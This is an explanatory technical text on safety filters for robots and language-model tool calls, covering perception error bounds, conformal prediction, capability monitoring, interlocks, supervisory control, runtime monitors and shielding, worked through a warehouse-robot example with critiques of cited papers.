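This test places no limit on the size of the command. Real brakes have limited force, so the filter may reach a point where it has no valid command sooner than the test indicates. In the example with an uncertain clearance, the required braking exceeds 1.6 metres per second squared as soon as h falls below ε. Designers often add a *slack variable*, which lets the command violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The program then always has a solution, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that it may not enforce the safety constraint.

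The inequality also determines how accurate the perception must be in each state. A simple model, in which errors shrink as the number of nearby training examples grows, then gives the number of examples the designer needs near that state. States with little room for error need more.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt and rate of tilt within limits. When they shifted the tilt reading by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 labelled images estimated the position and tilt from a virtual camera. However, the theorem didn't strictly cover the robust run with the camera, because the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, and because they had estimated the constants by sampling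 a grid of states.

### Where the error bound comes from

The simplest source of an error bound is a worst case, such as the accuracy that a manufacturer guarantees for a laser scanner. A learned program has no such guarantee. Dean and colleagues point out that most analyses of machine learning concern the average error, while the safety proof requires a bound at every state. If a camera program can miss the crate, the worst-case error is the full length of the aisle, so the robot can't move.

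A designer can instead accept a small probability that the bound is wrong. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, do this for the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They limit the probability that the safety envelope the car applies is smaller than the one it would need if it had full knowledge of the scene. In a simulated highway merge, they could trade safety against performance by choosing the risk level.

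Suppose the error in the robot's measured clearance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. To keep the chance of overestimating the clearance by more than ε below 1%, the filter must use an ε of 0.47 metres, which gives a speed limit of 2.36 metres per second at a measured 3 metres. Keeping the chance below 0.1% requires an ε of 0.62 metres, which lowers the limit to 2.27 metres per second. The limit falls so little only because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. The same can't be assumed for a camera program that occasionally overlooks a crate, because its errors aren't normally distributed.

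*Conformal prediction* derives a bound on the estimation error from recorded errors, without assuming a particular distribution. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use it inside a safety filter in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*. They run the machine M times with its true state known and record the largest estimation error in each run. They take the k-th smallest of these M values as the bound, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the failure rate the designer accepts. For 500 runs and a failure rate of 5%, k is 476.

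This works because a new run from the same source is equally likely to take any place when all 501 runs are ranked by largest error, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 476 is 476/501, just over 95%. The filter then treats every obstacle as larger by the resulting radius, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between measurements. Jahanshahi and Chen prove that, if their other assumptions about the estimator also hold, the machine stays safe throughout a run of fixed length with probability at least 1 − δ. In a simulation with noisy position readings and no direct speed measurement, the vehicle stayed safe more often than the promised 95%, and they attribute the difference to conservative assumptions elsewhere in the calculation.

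### What a 95% guarantee covers

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the recorded runs and the new one have the same joint probability in any order. Even then, the guarantee is an average over all runs and doesn't apply to each situation separately. Suppose nine runs in ten take place in well-lit aisles and the rest in dark ones. A bound that holds in 99% of the well-lit runs and only 60% of the dark ones still holds in about 95% overall, so a robot in a dark aisle has much less protection than the average implies.

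The guarantee also applies to whole runs. At a 5% failure rate, the error could exceed the bound at some point in up to 50 of a warehouse's 1,000 daily runs, on average. Most of these runs need not end in a collision, since the robot may be far from any obstacle at the time. Stricter guarantees need far more data, from at least 19 calibration runs for a 5% failure rate to at least 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

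Changed conditions break exchangeability, so calibration runs in daylight are a poor guide to errors at night. The safety filter can also change the conditions itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a machine among other moving agents, with an error bound calibrated using a controller that makes no allowance for error. Once the controller uses the bound, the machine moves differently, the other agents react differently, and the calibration data no longer represents the new conditions. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore calibrate with the filter running and repeat the process until the bound settles.

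Some methods extend the guarantee to changed conditions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the bound each time the controller changes, to cover the greatest effect the change could have on the errors. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes enlarging the bound to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the original. These methods require knowing how large the change can be, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of measuring such changes has limited their practical use, particularly for high-dimensional data.

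*Adaptive conformal inference* extends the method to data that changes over time. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it to decide when a machine should switch from its task to the safest policy available. Because adaptive conformal inference adjusts in response to its own errors, it suits gradual changes best. After a sudden change, the first error may already result in a collision.

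### What the sensors can't see

An error bound describes how wrong a measurement can be, so it does not cover a crate hidden behind a shelf, which produces no measurement. Averaging readings reduces noise but does not reveal the crate. For hidden areas, S(y) has to include states in which an obstacle stands just out of view, so the robot must be able to stop before the end of the floor it can see.

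If something may come out of the hidden area, the robot needs even more room. Suppose the robot can see 3 metres ahead and a person might step out at the far end and walk towards it at 1 metre per second. The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, which takes τ + v/a seconds. Adding the distance the person walks in that time to the robot's stopping distance lowers the speed limit from 2.62 to 1.78 metres per second.

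Limited sensing range has the same effect in an empty aisle. A robot that can see only 2 metres ahead may drive at no more than 2.03 metres per second, even if the nearest crate is 50 metres away. If it drove at 2.62 metres per second and a crate came into range, it would hit the crate at 1.6 metres per second despite full braking.

Ordinary barrier filters need the value of h everywhere, including beyond the range of the sensors. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, multiply the barrier condition by a factor that is zero far from obstacles and rises smoothly to one nearby. They prove that the machine still never leaves the safe set. But the proof assumes that the command changes h directly and can be as large as necessary, so a robot with limited braking must also limit its speed before it detects an obstacle.

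Poor visibility and occlusion can also combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes simulated drives in which a parked ambulance blocks part of the view. In rain at night, the perception system's confidence rose and then fell, and detection came late.

### The admissible action space

Research on automated driving treats limited sensors and damaged hardware together. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, define the admissible action space as

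A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int.

A_env contains the actions the surroundings allow, such as those with an acceptable risk of collision. A_int contains the actions the vehicle can perform properly in its present condition. A lane change may be safe given the traffic but fall outside A_int because the sensors that cover the rear have failed.

To calculate A_int, the vehicle needs a model of its own capabilities. Nolte and colleagues trace this idea to work by Markus Maurer around 2000 and to later networks of abilities that helped a vehicle choose its behaviour. In 2015 Andreas Reschka and colleagues developed it into skill and ability graphs. A *skill graph* breaks a manoeuvre into the capabilities it requires. For instance, to follow a given speed, a vehicle must control its motion along the road, which requires it to accelerate, decelerate and estimate its own motion. An *ability graph* is the version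 that runs in the vehicle, with a current performance rating for each capability.

Nolte and colleagues illustrate the effect with two automated cars that are meant to drive straight across a junction. One can't detect what is behind it. It may still cross, but it should avoid harsh braking because another car might be following closely. The other can't detect traffic that may be approaching from its left, so it can only stop.

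The proofs in the previous section assume that full braking is always available. If an internal limit rules out harsh braking, the designer has to repeat the calculation with the gentler deceleration. The right-hand column of the table above gives the speed limits for a warehouse robot whose unstable load restricts it to braking at 0.8 metres per second squared.

### Monitors that withdraw manoeuvres

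*A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor built for a research vehicle with a separate electric motor at each wheel. The monitor extends the capability graph down to individual motors, brakes and sensors, and rates each element on a four-level scale from "good" to "bad". Experts wrote rules for combining the ratings. For example, if the vehicle estimates its motion well and can probably brake well but accelerates badly, its control of speed is bad. A program converted these rules into a *Bayesian network*, which calculates how a fault in one part affects the probable condition of everything that depends on it.

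They replayed data from the real vehicle and inserted faults. The rating for acceleration fell from 90% to about 63% when one motor failed and to about 37% when two failed. The rating for braking stayed at 90% or above because they assumed the hydraulic brakes worked perfectly. When they also degraded the satellite positioning signal, the rating for following a set speed fell as low as 34% with one failed motor and 27% with two. They suggest withdrawing any manoeuvre rated below 50%, which in this case leaves only "stop".

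These percentages express the experts' rules and aren't measured probabilities that a manoeuvre will succeed. The rules apply only to the one scenario the experts wrote them for. Schubert and colleagues describe the approach as a template for early development and warn against releasing a safety-critical system that relies on expert intuition.

### Predicting control after an actuator fault

Simulation can replace some of that intuition. Schubert, Loba and colleagues predicted how far a car would stray sideways from its planned path during a lane change (*Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, 2024). The car, a research vehicle called MOBILE, can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately. They simulated 20,000 lane changes by combining 50 real road segments, 20 sets of manoeuvre settings and 20 sets of actuator conditions. The actuator conditions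 included normal operation and limits on steering angle, steering speed and wheel torque.

They trained a neural network on 16,000 of the runs to predict a range for the largest deviation. They then used 2,000 others to calibrate the range with conformal prediction and tested the result on the remainder:

| Intended coverage | Coverage in the test | Median width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.40% | 5.20 cm |
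| 95% | 93.72% | 5.73 cm |
| 99% | 99.14% | 8.21 cm |

The coverage was slightly too low at 90% and 95%. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about average coverage over many possible calibration sets, so coverage with a single set can vary somewhat.

To show how a vehicle could use the prediction, Schubert and colleagues considered a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that encounters a stopped vehicle and can either change lanes or brake. The narrowest part of the lane left 41 centimetres free on each side. In one fault case, the front right wheel could use only about 2% of its steering range. For a lane change with acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, the 95% model predicted a deviation of at most 24 centimetres, so the manoeuvre was allowed. The 99% model predicted up to 53 centimetres, which ruled it out. The simulated deviation was 19 centimetres, so the lane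 change would have worked, and the designer's choice of coverage determined whether the car could use it.

At 95% coverage, the simulated deviation exceeded the predicted upper bound in three of the 30 listed combinations of fault and acceleration, all in two of the more severe fault cases. For one of these combinations, the 99% model gave a lower bound than the 95% model, 18 centimetres instead of 26, although the deviation was 27. Each coverage level had its own separately trained network, so a higher level doesn't guarantee a wider range. None of these errors would have taken the car beyond the 41 centimetres, but they show that a good average can conceal weaker predictions for serious faults.

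The simulation left out sensor noise and delays, and the method assumes that the vehicle detects each fault correctly. Schubert and colleagues also note that the guarantee is useful only if the data represents the real vehicle. If the prediction rules out every manoeuvre, it can't determine which would do the least harm.

### When nobody notices the failure

The main objection to all these methods is that they tighten the limit only if something reveals that perception has worsened. Suppose dirt on a sensor raises the true error from 0.3 to 1.5 metres, but the filter still uses 0.3. It measures a clearance of 3 metres and permits a speed of 2.46 metres per second, when the crate is actually 1.5 metres away. Even if the robot brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the crate at about 1.8 metres per second.

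Delcore (2026) writes in *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* that driving systems in which one network handles everything from camera to steering become less safe in unpredictable ways when weather, image distortion or sensor faults impair perception.

One approach is to monitor perception separately. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from a monitor that detects likely perception failures. When the monitor flags one, the system constructs a plausible alternative version of the scene and compares the risk of the planned movement in both. An emergency manoeuvre may be needed for a small error about a pedestrian but not for a large one about a distant parked car. Comparing the risks reduces unnecessary stops, but it can't help if the monitor misses the failure.

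Testing before deployment can find some failures that a monitor would miss. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test that compares the actions a vehicle's perception permits with those a more accurate reference permits. Perception creates a potential safety risk if it permits an action that the reference forbids. In the warehouse, a distance reading that is 1.5 metres too long fails the test, but an equally large error in the other direction passes because it only slows the robot down. The method needs reference data, so it covers only recorded conditions.

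Designers can also make the filter treat every part of the floor without a recent, valid reading as occupied, so that a dead sensor stops the robot. This doesn't protect against a sensor that reports clear floor where a crate stands. A second sensor of a different type can catch this error if the filter always uses the shorter of the two distances. If each sensor misses a crate once in 1,000 approaches and the failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million. But if airborne dust blinds both at once, both may miss a crate almost as often as a single sensor would.

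## Theory: limits set by rules and discrete states

The rule that the robot must stand still while the gate is open is usually one of several interlocks. Engineers collect them in an *interlock table*, which lists the commands a machine may carry out under each condition. For a robot with a lifting fork, a small table might read:

| Gate | Fork | Commands the robot may carry out |
|---|---|---|
| closed | lowered | drive, lift, stand still |
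| closed | raised | lower, stand still |
| open | lowered or raised | stand still |

The safety filter reads two switches, finds the matching row in a table and rejects every command that isn't listed there. It doesn't calculate anything, and a safety engineer can check the whole table by reading it. Checking gets harder as conditions are added, because ten two-position switches have 1,024 combinations.

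The table also has a gap. Someone could walk in through the gate and close it behind them. The switches then give the same readings as when the work area is empty, so the robot may drive. To prevent this, the filter has to remember that the gate was open.

A *finite-state machine* provides this memory. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of events, and a transition function δ(q, e) that gives the next state when event e occurs in state q. To restrict a controller, the designer attaches a list of allowed actions A(q) to each state q.

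The gate rule needs three states. In "running", the robot may drive and lift. When the gate opens, the state machine moves to "gate open", in which the robot may only stand still. When the gate closes, the state machine moves to "waiting for reset", and the robot still may not move. The robot can start again only after someone has checked that the area is empty and pressed a button outside the fence.

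### Events that nobody can forbid

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built *supervisory control theory* (1987) on the difference between events a filter can block, such as the robot's commands, and events it can't, such as a person opening the gate. In their framework, as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes it, a *supervisor* can disable controllable events, such as the start of a drive, but has to let uncontrollable events happen.

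The supervisor must therefore sometimes forbid an action long before any harm would occur. Suppose the robot must never reach the warehouse's upper floor, and a separate system operates the goods lift. Once the robot has driven into the lift, the doors may close, and the lift may leave and arrive upstairs. The supervisor can't disable any of these three events, so it has to stop the robot from entering the lift.

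A computer can find such early prohibitions by working backwards. It marks the forbidden state, "robot upstairs", then marks every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a marked one, repeating until it finds no more. In the example, it marks the moving lift, then the closed lift, then the open lift with the robot inside. The supervisor disables every controllable event that leads into a marked state. If the search marks the starting state, no supervisor can enforce the rule.

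The general condition concerns sequences of events. Let L(G) be all the sequences that the machine can produce, K the sequences that the rule permits, K̄ all the beginnings of sequences in K, and Σ_uc the uncontrollable events. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) defines K as *controllable* if

K̄Σ_uc ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄.

A rule is controllable if every permitted beginning of a sequence of events is still permitted after adding any uncontrollable event that could happen next. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that can break down. Its user can decide whether to repair or dismantle it afterwards but can't prevent the breakdown, so a rule that excludes breakdowns isn't controllable. The usual remedy is to enforce the largest controllable part of the rule. For the lift, this means the robot may do everything except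 drive in.

If the supervisor can't observe every event, the rule must also be *observable*, meaning that whenever two histories look the same to the supervisor, one decision is right for both. Suppose a maintenance key can lock the lift to the ground floor, making it safe to enter. If the supervisor gets no signal from the key, it has to keep the robot out whether or not the lift is locked.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

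Computer security has a similar theory for programs. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens.

The proof assumes that the monitor has a record of the steps so far but no information about future ones, and that the program might end at any moment. The monitor therefore can't allow a violation on the chance that a later step will correct it. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. So each violation must occur at a definite step and be impossible to undo afterwards.

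"The robot never drives while the gate is open" has this form, but "Every pallet that the robot picks up eventually reaches its destination" is a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A robot that has stood in the aisle with its pallet for an hour hasn't violated this property, because it could still deliver the pallet tomorrow.

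Schneider specifies safety properties with *security automata*, state machines that read each step before the program carries it out. If the automaton has no transition for the step, the monitor stops the program. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. In another example, once a seller has taken a customer's payment, the automaton can forbid every action except providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

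Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happen makes it a safety property, because any violation then happens at a definite time. But that doesn't always make it enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so the deadline is still missed. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent the violation.

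A moving robot poses the same problem because terminating its control program doesn't stop the wheels at once. Enforcing a rule about where the robot can go therefore requires the braking calculation as well as the automaton.

The monitor must also receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages has to cover every way to send one, and that there may be many, some deep inside the system. Likewise, a rule against lifting while the gate is open fails if a maintenance panel can raise the fork without going through the filter.

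### Monitors that insert and hold back actions

Schneider saw no material difference between halting a program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, show that a monitor is more powerful if it can insert its own actions and suppress the program's. They call this model an *edit automaton*. It must be *sound* (its output always obeys the rule) and *transparent* (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule).

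Such a monitor could hold back the customer's payment until the seller has provided the service, then release both. If the service never comes, the payment never takes effect. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

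This works less well for physical actions. The monitor can delay the command to pick up a pallet, but if the controller waits for weight on the fork before planning a route, the delay stalls the whole task. Inserting an action is often more practical. If the robot hasn't delivered its pallet after a set number of steps, the monitor could command it to set the pallet down in a marked bay. This meets the requirement that every pallet eventually leaves the fork, provided the robot can still reach the bay.

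### Synthesising a shield

For larger sets of rules, a program can calculate the allowed actions from a logical specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the result a *shield*. They demonstrate the method with a learned controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

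The designer first writes these rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. With steps of one second, the rule for a valve that has just closed is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

A program then translates the formula into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as a sequence breaks a rule. For the valve, the automaton has to record the current position and how long the valve has held it.

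The shield also needs a coarse model of the tank, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The model must include every change in level that could happen in the real tank, but it doesn't have to predict the exact flow.

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game* between the environment, which chooses the next observation, and the controller, which chooses the next action. The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. Let W₀ be the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The program repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a loss:

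W_{i+1} = { g ∈ W_i : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ W_i }.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the *winning region* W. This is a control-invariant set for a discrete system. The allowed actions are those that keep the play inside it:

A(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow bring the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 they could bring it to 100, and the wear rule would prevent the controller from closing the valve in time. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

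Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. A coarse abstraction allows more such environments, so the shield blocks more actions than the real tank would require.

The guarantee fails if the abstraction is wrong. For example, if the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. The construction also treats any behaviour that the abstraction excludes as a win for the controller, so the shield blocks nothing from then on. This is reasonable in the proof, which covers only environments that match the abstraction. On a real machine, the designer should add a fallback for this case, because more caution is needed once the model has failed.

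### Before or after the controller's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which is called masking. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed.

The post-posed version works with an already trained controller that has no information about the shield. In its basic form, it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller instead rank several actions, so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one.

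When the shield replaces a proposed action during training, the designer has to decide how to reward the proposal. Penalising it discourages the controller from proposing unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The other option is to give the proposal the reward that the substitute earned, which doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

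The standard convergence guarantees for learning algorithms still apply, but in general the controller needs the shield's state as an input. Otherwise the shield would sometimes let the controller open the valve at 50 litres and sometimes not, depending on a timer the controller couldn't observe.

### The cost of more states and longer rules

The game's size is the number of automaton states multiplied by the number of abstraction states. One valve with a three-second rule needs six automaton states, three for each position. Five such valves need 6⁵, or 7,776, and with 100 water levels the game has about 778,000 states. With ten valves, it would have about six billion. Solving a safety game takes time roughly proportional to its number of transitions, so this growth soon becomes the main obstacle.

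In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but many practical rules need far fewer. A rule that restricts only the system's current state, such as "the level is below 100", needs just one automaton state besides the error state.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second and a shield for a simulated car in two seconds. The computation time depends only on the parts of the system that are relevant to the rules. In the warehouse, the colour of the crates would not affect it, even if the network receives the colour from a camera.

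The basic method assumes that the shield receives each observation without delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the method to observations that arrive late and also uses probabilistic shields, which suit environments where no action is completely safe.

### Restricting text and tool calls

The same methods work for a language model, whose actions are *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. The model outputs one token at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. In *constrained decoding*, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a required format, and the model selects from the rest. Constrained decoding is a preemptive shield whose automaton takes the text so far as its input.

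Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot with commands such as "DRIVE 0.8". The automaton allows only a number after "DRIVE" and only "STOP" while the gate is open. It must also block any token that fits the format so far but leaves no way to complete a valid command.

The format doesn't ensure that a command is sensible, since "DRIVE 0.8" is valid even when there is a crate in the way. It also doesn't ensure that the output ends, which is a liveness property. If the format allows numbers of any length, a model can keep adding digits forever without violating it. A maximum length fixes this, because exceeding it is a violation at a definite step.

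A fixed format can also reduce accuracy. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models diagnose cases in traditional Chinese medicine under a protocol that requires a single-line conclusion in a fixed form. On a scale from 0 to 1, the protocol raised scores by about 0.27 for a model that often failed to finish its reasoning, but lowered them by 0.09 to 0.12 for two models that already kept to the format. Further tests indicated that the format caused these decreases.

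Many language models can also call *tools*, programs that perform actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. A state machine can unlock each tool only at the right stage of a task, so that a refund tool works only after someone has approved the claim. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company behind the system, describes a filter that uses the action, the policy and the current state to decide whether to permit each call, refuse it or refer it to a person. In one example, the system refers an email request to a person, but refuses the same request after the state has changed. If the check itself fails, the system refuses or defers the call.

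A permit carries a fingerprint of the state for which the filter issued it, and the program that runs the tools rejects the permit if the state no longer matches. This prevents a call from running if the state has changed since the filter checked it. Fatmi calls the filter impossible to bypass and reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. However, the preprint reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit. By this definition, about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose in the test, but a filter in real use would have to withstand those as well.

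### A consultation with nine states

Liu and colleagues place their diagnostic model inside a larger assistant that runs each consultation as a state machine. The states are INIT, COLLECT, DIAGNOSE, PLAN, PRESCRIBE, REVIEW, FOLLOWUP, COMPLETED and ABORTED. The machine rejects any transition that isn't on its list. Leaving COLLECT also requires a symptom completeness of at least 0.6, and leaving DIAGNOSE requires a diagnostic confidence of at least 0.7.

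Completeness measures how much the assistant has learned about the main complaint, the other symptoms, the tongue and the pulse. If these four count equally, knowing two gives a completeness of 0.5, which is too low, and knowing three gives 0.75. The confidence score used to decide whether a consultation advances gives a weight of 0.3 to the model's token probabilities and 0.7 to a measure of meaning. If these estimates are 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.71, which is just enough to advance.

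Liu and colleagues write the rule for leaving COLLECT as

G((COLLECT ∧ completeness < 0.6 ∧ ¬forced) → X COLLECT).

This is a safety property, because a violation occurs at the step where the machine leaves COLLECT too early. But the condition "¬forced" exempts consultations that the machine forces onward after too many turns, a deadlock or a timeout. If the patient asks to stop answering questions, the machine raises the completeness score to the threshold, so the rule holds even though the assistant has learned nothing new. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that every diagnosis is based on 60% of the information.

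### Is "eventually reviewed" a safety invariant?

Another rule concerns prescriptions:

G(PRESCRIBE → F(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED)),

where F means "eventually". Every prescription must at some point lead to a review or to the end of the consultation. Liu and colleagues present this as a safety invariant that the machine enforces while it runs.

The rule that REVIEW must eventually follow PRESCRIBE is a liveness property under Schneider's distinction. No record of an unfinished consultation can show a violation, however long the prescription has been waiting, because a later REVIEW would still satisfy the rule. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce the rule, because halting in PRESCRIBE prevents the review.

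The state machine could still enforce the guarantee by other means. If its list allows only REVIEW and ABORTED after PRESCRIBE, the prescription can't go straight to FOLLOWUP, which is a safety property. A timeout can then move a stalled consultation to ABORTED, much as an edit automaton inserts an action. Both mechanisms work only while the program is running, so a crash in PRESCRIBE could leave the prescription without a review. Liu and colleagues leave a mechanical check of the transitions to future work. Their benchmark ends at the diagnosis and doesn't test the state machine, which they check with a separate suite of 21 tests.

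The rule's wrong name matters less than its failure to prevent the harm. The rule would still hold if a patient received a prescription on Monday and took the medicine before a review on Friday, or if the consultation ended in ABORTED after the patient had taken the medicine. A better rule is that no prescription may reach the patient before its review. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the release. If the review stalls, the patient gets no prescription, which can also be harmful, so the clinic still needs someone to deal with overdue reviews.

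The assistant already applies some checks of this kind before it releases a prescription. It looks for forbidden combinations of ingredients, doses above the permitted maximum for 15 toxic herbs, and herbs banned in pregnancy. Each of these violations is visible in the prescription itself.

### When the machine is in the wrong state

Even a perfect list of allowed actions doesn't help if the machine fails to enter the state it applies to. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical assistant that handled more than 55,000 dialogues within two months on a national telehealth platform. Its state machine has six states, including an emergency state in which the assistant follows a fixed protocol.

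A learned classifier decides whether a patient needs emergency care. In evaluation, 72% of its alarms were correct, but it detected only 49% of the emergencies. At that rate, 51 of every 100 patients in an emergency would continue with the ordinary dialogue, and the protocol would never start. Patients on the platform could ask for a human specialist at any time, but someone who doesn't recognise an emergency has no particular reason to ask.

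Shaposhnikov and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below 2% of non-emergencies, and they conclude from their results that the safety layer is reliable. A 49% detection rate doesn't support that conclusion for emergencies. Lowering the threshold would detect more emergencies but would also send more patients to emergency care unnecessarily.

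## Theory: the two kinds of limit compared on one robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has no stopping-distance formula, only a zone table:

| Measured clearance | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| above 3 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 to 3 m | 0.5 m/s |
| below 1 m | stop |

*Speed Maps* (2021) describes a similar scheme for mobile robots in an office, but its zones depend on location instead of clearance. Its designers drew the map by hand. Corridors are green zones, where a robot may speed up, and rooms and cubicles are red zones, where it must move slowly. Each blind corner has a red zone with a yellow one around it, so without any calculation the robot slows down for people it can't see yet.

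We can check whether the zone table is safe with the formula from the earlier sections, using a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, a reserve of 0.2 metres and a perception error bound of 0.3 metres. Each row needs checking only at its smallest clearance. At 3 metres, the formula allows 2.46 metres per second and the table allows 1.5. At 1 metre, the formula allows 0.93 and the table allows 0.5. The table is therefore safe, because the robot has room to stop even if it crosses into the next zone at the previous row's speed.

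But the robot loses time under the table, which makes it slow down when the clearance falls to 3 metres, whereas the formula would let it hold 1.5 metres per second until the clearance fell to 1.58 metres. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a computed limit for a factory robot, whose stop zone consists of spheres around the arm's links that grow as the robot speeds up. Production took 11% longer with this limit than with no safety interventions, a smaller delay than under a conventional rule that sets speed by distance.

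### A wet floor

Now let a wet floor cut the robot's deceleration to 0.4 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.38 metres before the brakes act and 2.81 metres while braking, 3.19 metres in total. At a measured clearance of 3 metres, it can rely on only 2.7, so the table fails even if the designer gives up the reserve. In the worst case, the robot hits the crate at 0.62 metres per second. The formula lowers its limit if it receives the new deceleration:

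| Measured clearance | Zone table | Formula, dry floor | Formula, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.97 m/s | 1.58 m/s |
| just above 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.46 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.83 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.93 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 0.8 m | stop | 0.66 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

The table is wrong only between 3 and about 3.7 metres. Moving the upper line to 3.7 metres would repair it for this floor.

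The formula's advantage depends on detecting the loss of grip. If nothing reports the wet floor, the formula still allows 2.46 metres per second at 3 metres, and the robot can hit the crate at 2.1 metres per second, more than three times as fast as under the table. The table leaves unused some of the room that the formula uses to gain speed, and this happens to protect the robot against errors that nobody considered. The table's top row stays safe until the deceleration falls to 0.53 metres per second squared, a third of the normal value.

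A robot can measure its grip only by braking, and in an emergency that is too late. It could test its brakes at low speed, or the designer could assume that the floor is wet everywhere. If the designer did so, the robot would not need to detect its grip on this floor, and the formula would still allow twice the speed that the table allows at 2 metres.

### Capability and permission

One of the warehouse doors leads to a sterile room for packing medical supplies. The door is open and the floor is dry, so the robot could drive in, turn round and leave without touching anything, but site rules forbid it to enter because its wheels would bring in dirt. That rule can't be derived from the equations of motion, so a limit based only on physics would let the robot in, even with a perfect model of its brakes.

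The wet floor changed the robot's *capability*, meaning what its hardware and software can currently do, while the sterile room concerns its *permission*, meaning what someone with authority over the site lets it do. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the robotics industry confuses the two when it treats a successful demonstration as a reason to deploy a robot. In its scheme, an authorisation covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same robot may be authorised for a warehouse but not for a care home. If a care home resident asks for insulin, a robot that could fetch it should refuse and call the nursing staff, because giving medication is outside its authorised scope.

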